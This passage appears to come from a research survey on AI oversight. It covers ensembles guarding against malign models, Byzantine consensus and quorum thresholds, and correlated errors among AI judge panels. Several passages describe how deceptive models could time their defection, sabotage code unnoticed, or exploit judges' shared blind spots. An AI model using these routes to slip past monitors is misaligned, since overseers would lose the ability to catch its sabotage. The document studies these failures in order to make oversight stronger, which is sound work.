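Vanessa Kosoy turned this into a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose malign models have a total starting weight of at most ε, the true model has at least δ, and the system discards every model below δ. The system answers "yes" if the models predicting "yes" outweigh those predicting "no" by more than ε, because the malign models could not have changed that result. It answers "no" if "no" leads by more than ε. If neither side leads by that much, it gives the remaining models' answer when they all agree and asks when they don't.

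The person would then answer about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. At first each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later each eliminates at least one model. With ε at 1 percent and δ at 0.01 percent, that is roughly 107 questions. Christiano accepted this calculation for people who always answer the same way, but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

Christiano and Cohen disagree about whether an honest model is longer or shorter than a malign one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand and 100 extra bits by a factor of about 10³⁰. Christiano argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the honest one to be 100 bits longer. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a malign model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it.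 Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a long one and then run it.

They also disagreed about whether malign models would all choose the same important moment, in which case a single question to the person would expose all of them. Cohen thought they probably would, since no individual model benefits from waiting for a less valuable moment just to use up the person's time. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid any moment when the system was almost certain to ask.

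Christiano also raised two practical problems. First, efficient learning methods tend to find one good model and run only that, so keeping a large collection would multiply the compute needed for every decision. Second, waiting for an answer is not always safe, because the other systems may gain an advantage if all the well-behaved ones stop to ask at the same moment.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that Christiano's argument and five others fail to show that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Even if they are right, the scheme works only for decisions that the person can make well, because it treats whatever the person does as correct. It does not help with sabotage in code that the person would miss.

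### Acting on the most cautious model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to block dangerous actions without asking anyone. The method multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts. It rejects the action if the theory with the highest product predicts too high a risk.

Suppose the true theory has 10 percent of the weight and puts the chance of harm at 90 percent, while a false theory has the other 90 percent of the weight and puts it at 5 percent. Weight times probability is 0.09 for the true theory and 0.045 for the false one, so the system uses the true theory's estimate and reports a risk of 90 percent. A weighted average would be 13.5 percent. But if the true theory has only 4 percent of the weight, the false one has the higher product and the system reports 5 percent.

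Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the reported risk is never below the true risk after enough observations. The true theory again needs a positive starting weight, and the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. Here too, an imitator that has agreed with the true theory on every observation so far keeps its weight relative to that theory, but it now has to outweigh the true theory many times over to hide a large risk.

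*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this kind of reasoning from beliefs to decisions. Its agent considers hypotheses that promise a reward for following their advice. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose advice earns the promised reward. As in logical induction, a good hypothesis doesn't need a majority, and its influence depends on its results. But logical induction stops a trader's budgeted copy when it could have lost its whole budget, whereas this agent must keep testing a hypothesis even after its advice has earned less than promised.

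These tests can become very rare. An agent that tested a hypothesis on decisions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would test it only 20 times in the first million decisions. But each test requires the agent to follow the hypothesis's advice, and a hypothesis whose predictions have all held so far can fail when the stakes are highest. If the agent controls something dangerous, even one test may be too risky.

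## Byzantine consensus and the share of honest votes

A consensus protocol gives each participant one vote, however often that participant has been right, so honest participants need enough votes from the start. In logical induction, by contrast, an honest program can start with almost no money because its influence grows with its track record.

### One liar among three

Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that three computers can't reach agreement if one is faulty and tells the other two different things. Engineers had previously assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. Lamport and colleagues retold the proof in 1982 as a story about generals. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and any one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and they must obey the order if the commander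 is loyal.

Lieutenant 1 could face either of two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and says, "He told me to retreat."
- The commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. It must attack in the first, so it will also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells it to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. In the second case, therefore, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. Further discussion doesn't help, because the traitor can keep telling the same lie.

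The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing three of the nine parts. If one of them were a traitor, only three parts would be disloyal, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that a looser goal, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many.

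Four generals can agree on an order despite one traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still each have two correct versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

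With more traitors, the generals also have to relay the messages that were relayed to them. Passing on one general's order takes 9 messages among four generals, but 3,609 among ten generals who must cope with three traitors.

### Why a quorum needs two-thirds

Many modern protocols count signed votes, and a decision takes effect once it has a quorum of q votes. Suppose there are n participants, of whom up to f are dishonest. The quorum has to satisfy two conditions:

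- **Progress:** the dishonest participants may refuse to vote, so the others must be able to form a quorum without them. This requires q ≤ n − f.
- **Consistency:** two conflicting decisions must never both get a quorum. Any two quorums have at least 2q − n members in common. If this number is greater than f, at least one shared member is honest, and an honest participant doesn't vote for both decisions. This requires 2q − n > f.

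Together, the conditions imply n > 3f. The smallest possible group has n = 3f + 1 members and a quorum size of q = 2f + 1, so any two quorums share at least f + 1 members.

A group of ten can tolerate three dishonest participants with a quorum of seven, since any two quorums share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. Suppose a fourth participant is dishonest and the other six are evenly split on whether to release an AI model. The four can sign both decisions, so "release" and "do not release" each get seven votes.

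### Signatures and deadlines

Signatures would have exposed the traitor in the story of the three generals. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and follow a fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. Pease and colleagues proved that with signatures, 2f + 1 participants are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, so a simple majority of honest participants is enough.

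Lamport later noted that the signatures in this proof only have to withstand random failures, not an intelligent adversary. An oversight scheme whose AI systems may lie on purpose would need real cryptographic signatures, and each system would have to keep its signing key secret from the others.

A simple majority of honest participants is enough only if messages also arrive by a known deadline. If four of nine participants are dishonest and messages may be delayed, an honest participant can't tell whether a missing vote is late or was withheld. It can count on receiving only five votes, including its own, and the other four may all come from dishonest participants. Two honest participants could then reach opposite decisions before they can compare the signatures.

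In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied networks in which message delays have a limit, but nobody knows what it is or when it starts to apply. A group in such a network needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f dishonest ones, even if participants sign their messages.

| | Known deadline for messages | Unknown deadline |
|---|---|---|
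| Without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| With signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

If delays have no limit, a consensus protocol that makes no random choices cannot tolerate even one failure. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer credit this result to Fischer and colleagues in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*. Protocols that make random choices can avoid this restriction.

For AI oversight, a simple majority of honest voters is therefore enough if all the voters report to one trusted program that waits for every vote until a fixed deadline. If the voters run at different companies and have to reach agreement among themselves, more than two-thirds of them must be honest when someone can delay their messages.

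### The price of an identity

Blockchains that anyone may join weight votes by computing power or stake to guard against Sybil identities. The required honest shares stay much the same, but they are shares of computing power or stake instead of people.

Voting with computing power takes a lot of computation, because honest participants have to keep working even when nobody attacks. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) cites an estimate that Bitcoin used at least 22 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in 2018, enough to power Ireland. The paper proposes a system that needs less computation, in which every newcomer solves a puzzle. Once a certain fraction of the membership has changed, everyone has to solve another puzzle or leave.

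In the simpler version of this system, the resources honest participants use grow in proportion to the attacker's. In the better version, they grow only with the square root of the attacker's, like the rate the same researchers later conjectured for blockchains.

But the better version's guarantee holds only if the attacker has at most one-eighteenth of all computing power, so honest participants must control about 94 percent of it to be sure of holding more than half of the identities. The simpler version requires more than 83 percent. An honest majority of votes can therefore require a much larger honest majority of computing power.

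### Cheating with less than half of the power

In Bitcoin, participants called miners compete to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. When two versions of the transaction history conflict, participants accept the longer one. A miner with more than half of the computing power can always build the longer version and so rewrite recent history.

In 2013, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a miner can profit from breaking the rules with much less than half of the mining power. In selfish mining, a miner keeps a new block secret and starts working on the next one, while the other miners continue from the last public block. When they start to catch up, the selfish miner publishes its hidden blocks, which replace theirs, and the other miners earn nothing for the replaced blocks.

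The strategy pays if the selfish miner's share of the power exceeds

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

where γ is the fraction of honest power that builds on the selfish miner's block when two versions are equally long. The threshold is one-third if γ is zero and one-quarter if γ is one half. With γ at zero, a miner with 40 percent of the power gets about 48 percent of the rewards. If miners follow the rules only when that pays best, an honest majority is not enough to keep them honest. Honest miners would need between two-thirds and three-quarters of the power, or even more if γ is higher.

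A mining pool called Qubic ran a selfish mining campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero in 2025. In September, 18 blocks of Monero's history were replaced, which cancelled more than a hundred transactions. Researchers who reconstructed the campaign found no lasting majority. They estimated that Qubic held an average of 23 to 34 percent of the mining power during the suspected attacks, and concluded that it mostly earned less than it would have by following the rules. Unprofitable attacks can still do damage, so a threshold based on profit doesn't protect against an attacker with other goals.

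### What it costs to buy a majority

The economist Eric Budish asks how much it would cost to corrupt the participants, instead of assuming that most of them are honest. Miners compete for each block's reward p until they spend about as much on mining as they earn. An attacker who outpaces them for t blocks therefore has to spend slightly more than t × p. To deter an attack worth V, the reward must satisfy

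p > V / t

Suppose an attack takes six blocks and could steal $1 billion. To deter it, the reward would have to exceed $167 million per block, or about $8.8 trillion a year at Bitcoin's rate of one block every ten minutes. The attacker also collects rewards for the blocks it adds, which lowers the cost of attacking. Budish's main point is that defenders have to pay all the time, while an attacker pays only during the attack. An attack costs more if it would make the attacker's own specialised machines worthless.

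In August 2020, an attacker rented enough computing power to hold a majority on Ethereum Classic, a smaller blockchain, and replaced more than 3,500 blocks. The analysis firm Bitquery estimated that the attacker paid about $192,000 for the power and spent about $5.6 million worth of coins twice, about 29 times the cost of the attack.

Proof of stake can make an attack more expensive because the attack leaves evidence. If two conflicting decisions each have signatures from two-thirds of the stake, at least one-third of the stake must have signed both. The protocol can confiscate that stake. With $90 billion staked, the attackers would lose at least $30 billion, and honest participants would lose nothing.

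Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden worked out in 2024 when such punishment is possible. If messages arrive by a known deadline, a proof-of-stake protocol can make attacks expensive as long as the attacker has less than two-thirds of the stake. If the deadline is unknown, no protocol can make attacks expensive for an attacker with a third or more. They also showed that Bitcoin-style protocols can't do so once an attacker has half of the resources.

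Confiscation deters only participants that value what they would lose. An AI system with a vote but no property has nothing at stake unless the overseer finds something else to take away that matters to the system's goals.

Bribery can be much cheaper than buying a majority. Vitalik Buterin gave an example in 2015 that applies to any vote where people earn a reward for agreeing with the majority. Suppose the reward is $10. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes for a false answer, payable only if the true answer wins.

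| | The false answer wins | The true answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the false answer | $10 from the system | $11 from the briber |
| Vote for the true answer | nothing | $10 from the system |

A voter earns more by voting for the false answer, whatever the others do. If all the voters see this and care only about money, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. The briber still needs enough capital to make the promise credible, about $1,100 for a hundred voters. The attack works even if the voters don't communicate or trust one another. To resist it, a majority would have to vote truthfully against their own financial interest. Aiyer and colleagues call such participants altruistic in their fault-tolerance model.

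### Language models that try to agree

Consensus proofs assume that honest participants carry out the protocol correctly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement by talking. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents announced a number and gave a reason, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or without a result after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

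Without any dishonest agents, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. One Byzantine agent was enough to sharply reduce the number of successful runs. The honest agents usually failed by running out of time (a liveness failure) and rarely by settling on a wrong number (a safety failure). The stopping rule made timeouts more likely. If four Byzantine agents never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must, so one hesitant agent can block the result.

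One Byzantine agent in nine is well below the one-third limit, and the Byzantine agents couldn't send different messages to different recipients. The experiment doesn't contradict the theorems, because the models weren't following a consensus algorithm. Without Byzantine agents, a short program could finish the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number, since they all see the same list.

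In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) show how much a fixed rule can help. They gave a similar task to 15 honest agents, all copies of a small Llama model. Some Byzantine agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate seven Byzantine ones. In one set of experiments, with ten runs per setting, the agents agreed 70 percent of the time with no Byzantine agents, 10 percent with two and 30 percent with four.

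The researchers then added a filter that removed the B highest and B lowest numbers from the list before each honest agent saw it, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. Agreement rose to about 100 percent. The filter doesn't need the exact value of B. When it removed six numbers from each end, the agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four Byzantine agents.

The filter worked even beyond the theoretical limit, but only because these attackers chose extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the honest range. Both experiments used small models, and stronger ones may agree more reliably. But an overseer has little reason to rely on that, because ordinary software can run the protocol and leave only the judgements to the models.

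### Protocols for answers in words

A filter can't sort written answers from lowest to highest, so some protocols have models rate them. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), one group of models writes answers and another scores them on five criteria. The protocol then finds the geometric median of each answer's scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores move this point much less than they would an average. The protocol assumes signatures, a known deadline and an honest majority in both groups.

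Jo and Park tested the protocol with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of dishonest ones, who gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The protocol chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the bad one with seven, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest. One likely reason is that the dishonest evaluators all gave the same scores, while the honest ones disagreed, rating one wrong answer anywhere from 17 to 94 out of 100. The honest side may therefore need more than a bare majority when its members disagree and the dishonest evaluators vote alike.

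Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let every agent judge the others' answers for itself:

1. Each agent solves the problem and scores its own answer.
2. It receives the other agents' answers and scores them too.
3. It discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest, and the agents repeat the process.

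In one test, four honest copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversarial agents on competition mathematics problems. The honest majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. With an earlier method, which relies on agents' self-reported confidence, it was right 10 percent of the time, because the adversaries always claimed to be certain.

However, the honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any answers. Six rounds of communication took 91 calls to the models and made the result slightly worse. The protocol limited the harm that adversaries did, but the honest agents would have avoided it entirely by working alone. Weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo agents had more to gain, and in another test their accuracy rose from about 24 percent to between 26 and 38 percent.

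Three adversaries among seven is more than a third, but this protocol depends on the agents' ability to recognise a correct answer, which the classical theorems don't assume. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. Their adversaries sent answers from a weaker model, which may be easier to spot than a carefully constructed false proof.

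| Protocol | Honest share it assumes | Dishonest agents in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in Anand and Pappas | more than two-thirds | extreme numbers only |
| Scoring in Jo and Park | more than half of each group | up to 7 of 15 evaluators |
| Self-scoring in Lee and colleagues | at most F unreliable agents among each agent's contacts | up to 3 of 7 |

### Consensus as an AI safety measure

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI models on every critical decision and acting only when a quorum agrees. To tolerate f faulty or deceptive models, they would use 3f + 1 models, preferably with different designs, training data and suppliers. Tolerating one bad model takes four, so it costs about four times as much compute, plus the time the models need to agree.

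The proposal's advantage is that its quorum arithmetic works even if the overseer can't tell which models are deceptive, provided that fewer than a third of them are bad. But deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments, and one of their examples allows too small a quorum. They suggest that a system of five models, one of which may be faulty, could act once "at least 3 (or 4)" agree. It needs four, because two groups of three may have only the faulty model in common, and that model could approve "brake" with one group and "accelerate" with the other.

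In another example, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on. The majority is right here, but the protocol would also overrule the fifth module if it were the only one to detect a real person. deVadoss and Artzt suggest different thresholds for different decisions. A rule that lets any one module stop the car would save the person in that second case, but it would also let any one faulty module stop the car for no reason.

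They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if more than f models share a flaw, and that models with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They recommend using consensus alongside alignment, not as a replacement for it.

### Agreement is not truth

The original theorems guarantee that honest participants agree, but not that their decision is correct. Lamport and colleagues write that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data, and that a solution can only ensure that all processors use the same data. They also argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That may be reasonable for a battle plan, but the question of whether an AI system has sabotaged its safety tests has a correct answer. If four honest reviewers get it right and three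 get it wrong, two dishonest votes can make the wrong answer win five to four.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, prove that no voting rule can close this gap by itself. In their example, a request would give permission to change a company's live systems to a software account that should only be able to read data. Several AI validators examine the same evidence, follow the protocol exactly and approve the request. A safe request could have produced the same signatures and votes, so a rule based only on votes must either approve both requests or reject both.

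The overseer therefore needs something besides votes, such as a trusted program that can check the answer, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest validators will make the same mistake. A dispute game has such a check because its referee repeats the disputed step.

He and Yu add mistaken validators to the quorum arithmetic. Let e be the largest number of honest validators who wrongly approve the same false claim, and u the largest number who fail to approve a true one. The quorum must then satisfy three conditions:

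- q > f + e, so that liars and mistaken validators together can't approve a false claim.
- 2q − n > f, so that two conflicting decisions can't both pass.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that true claims can still pass.

With ten validators, three of them dishonest, the only possible quorum is seven. A false claim passes if four of the seven honest validators endorse it by mistake, and a true claim can fail if one honest validator rejects it. If the overseer can be sure that at most one validator is dishonest, a quorum of seven withstands five mistaken approvals and two mistaken rejections.

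The classical theorems give f a precise role, but they don't show how large e is likely to be, so an overseer has to measure e. Ten validators that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

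## Panels of AI judges whose errors coincide

An overseer who asks nine AI judges instead of one hopes that their mistakes will cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. His jury theorem, as Karge (2026) states it in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, applies to judges who choose between two answers by majority vote. Each judge must have the same probability p of being right, and p must be above one half. The judges must also be independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one judge's mistake does not change the probability of another's.

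Under these conditions, a panel's accuracy rises toward 100 percent as it adds judges. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of nine 90 percent and a majority of 25 about 98 percent. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time.

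### A hostile minority

Now suppose some of the nine judges always vote for the wrong answer, while the others are still honest and right 70 percent of the time. A correct majority then needs five votes from the honest judges alone.

| Hostile judges among nine | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 42% |

With two hostile judges, the panel does worse than a single honest judge. An overseer who can't tell which judges are honest still does better with the vote than with a judge picked at random from this panel, which would be right only 54 percent of the time.

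The hostile judges can do this much damage only if they know the right answer, so a more capable hostile judge is more dangerous. If the hostile judges are no better informed than the honest ones and reverse their own verdicts, the majority is still right 77 percent of the time.

Karge notes that a later version of the theorem lets the judges differ in accuracy, as long as their average accuracy is above one half. This gives a required share for honest judges. If honest judges are right with probability p and hostile ones never are, a large panel finds the truth only if the honest share is above

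1 / (2p)

If each honest judge is right with probability p, enlarging the panel helps only when the honest share exceeds 83 percent for p = 0.6, 71 percent for p = 0.7 or 56 percent for p = 0.9. Good judges can manage with less than the two-thirds honest share that consensus protocols often need, while weak judges need more. At p = 0.7, a panel of nine with two hostile judges has an honest share of 78 percent, so a bigger panel with the same mix would do better, and 99 judges, 22 of them hostile, would be right about 86 percent of the time. With three hostile judges among nine, the honest share is 67 percent, and enlarging the panel makes it less accurate.

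Karge proposes letting judges abstain. Judges first answer practice questions and learn how they did. Only those confident that they are right more than half the time then vote on the final question. This removes weak judges, but a strategic judge could answer every practice question correctly and then vote for the wrong answer.

### Nine judges that count as two

The calculations so far assume that honest judges make their mistakes independently. If they don't, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of judges:

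n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the average of their votes varies as much from question to question as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The correlation r is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. When r is above 0, this effective number of judges approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it.

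| Error correlation r | Nine judges count as | Any number of judges counts as at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The effective number of judges doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. For example, suppose two panels of nine judges each answer 800 yes-or-no questions. On the first panel, exactly four judges are wrong on each of 180 questions. On the second, all nine are wrong on 30 questions and exactly one is wrong on each of another 450. No judge on either panel is wrong on the remaining questions. If the errors are spread evenly among the judges, every judge on both panels makes 80 mistakes, and every pair of judges errs together 30 times. Both panels therefore have an error correlation of 0.31 and an effective number of 2.6 judges, but the first panel's majority is never wrong, while the second's is wrong on 30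 questions.

An overseer has to measure how often most of the panel fails at once, and can't calculate this from how often pairs of judges fail together. A paper by He and Yu makes the same point about AI validators.

### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities, on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, many times more than independent failures would have produced. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

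Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent against 13 percent. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

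Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions would agree 82 percent of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91 percent of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 percent is halfway between 82 percent and full agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. By this measure, more capable models from different developers make more similar mistakes.

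Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller model in its family as correct, and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when a judge shares a model's mistake and so marks the wrong answer as right.

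*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the r in the formula above, which these studies don't. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

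When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong on 29 of 319 items, or 9.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02 percent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. However, the trend Kim and Goel found gives no reason to expect their errors to be less alike.

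Some designs assume that agents err independently. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that five agents, each with a 5 percent error rate, reach a wrong majority only 0.11 percent of the time. They justify the assumption by giving each agent a different random seed. If all five shared a blind spot covering 1 percent of tasks, the majority would be wrong at least 1 percent of the time, about nine times the calculated rate. Adding more agents with the same blind spot would not bring the error rate below 1 percent.

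### When agreement is good evidence

Voting among models works in some subjects. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and compared ways of choosing one. Taking the model's own most common answer gave 11 correct choices. Taking the most common answer among four models from different companies, each of which solved the problem once, gave 17. This was the maximum possible, because only 17 problems had a correct solution among the 12. On graduate-level science questions, the four-model panel's advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

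Mathematics favours voting because there are many ways to be wrong. If four models make four different mistakes, no wrong answer gains a majority. Liu's model of the process separates how often models fail together from how often they then give the same answer. The probability that all M models agree on a wrong answer is

sᴹ × (1 − a)k/k × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)

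where a is the models' average accuracy, k is 1/r − 1, and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer.

If four models are each right 70 percent of the time and r = 0.5, all four are wrong on about 12 percent of questions, compared with 0.8 percent if they were independent. If erring models choose the tempting answer half the time (s = 0.5), all four choose it on only 0.8 percent of questions. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s = 1 and all four choose it about 12 percent of the time.

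Liu's measurements fit this account. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3 percent of the science questions, and 14 percent of a broader set with up to ten options per question.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Consensus is Not Verification*, that voting fails on yes-or-no questions. For each question about facts, common sense, expert knowledge or future events, they collected 25 answers from each of five open models. None of five ways of combining the 125 votes was consistently better than a single answer, and on future events all of them did about as well as guessing. Making the models' answers more random hardly helped, changing a model's most common answer to a question only 2.9 percent of the time.

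Shared knowledge can't be the only reason models agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

AI judges often answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code contains sabotage. An overseer could also ask each judge to name the faulty line. Several judges independently naming the same line out of a thousand is much better evidence than several judges only saying "yes". Asking for the line doesn't help when they all say "no", because there is only one way to report that nothing is wrong.

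### Separate limits for liars and honest mistakes

Real panels may contain both dishonest judges and honest ones who make the same mistake. In He and Yu's "honest quorum" model, the limit on dishonest validators covers the worst case, while the limits on honest mistakes, e and u, are statistical. With a tolerance of 5 percent, for example, in at least 95 percent of cases at most e honest validators approve the same false claim, and at most u fail to approve a true one.

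He and Yu illustrate what this means for the quorum with invented numbers for two panels of seven validators, one of whom is dishonest.

| Panel | e | u | Smallest safe quorum | Largest quorum that true claims can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Models from three families | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

On the panel of copies, the liar and five mistaken validators can give a false claim six votes, so only a unanimous quorum is sure to block it. But a true claim gets only four votes if the liar refuses to vote for it and two honest validators reject it, so no quorum can both block every false claim and pass every true one. On the mixed panel, a false claim gets at most three votes and a true one at least five. A quorum of five therefore works, but a quorum of four could let two conflicting decisions pass.

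A panel also needs fewer validators if the overseer treats honest mistakes separately from dishonesty. If the overseer counted the two mistaken validators on the mixed panel as dishonest, the classical rule would require ten validators. But honest validators never sign two conflicting decisions, so under He and Yu's conditions six validators with a quorum of four would be enough.

The model's accuracy depends on the estimate of e, and the failures that matter most are rare. An overseer who sees no false approvals in 300 independent tests can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 2.9 percent of the items, so even a unanimity rule would have let those errors through.

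An adversary can also make the estimate irrelevant by choosing the cases. Suppose all the judges overlook a kind of sabotage that appears in a thousandth of ordinary code. An AI that discovers this can use that kind of sabotage every time. For this reason, He and Yu recommend including traps in the tests, such as forged evidence that all the validators share, and repeating the tests whenever a model, its instructions or its tools change.

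### What a more varied panel buys

The usual advice is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated what this does for two overseers who check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The rate at which two overseers both accept a false claim is the rate expected if they were independent, plus an amount that depends on the correlation r between their errors. Suppose each accepts 20 percent of false claims. With r = 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while halving both error rates and keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 percent.

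Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of models, and how often both accepted a false claim, for 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an overseer gains far more by testing particular pairs than by choosing models from different families.

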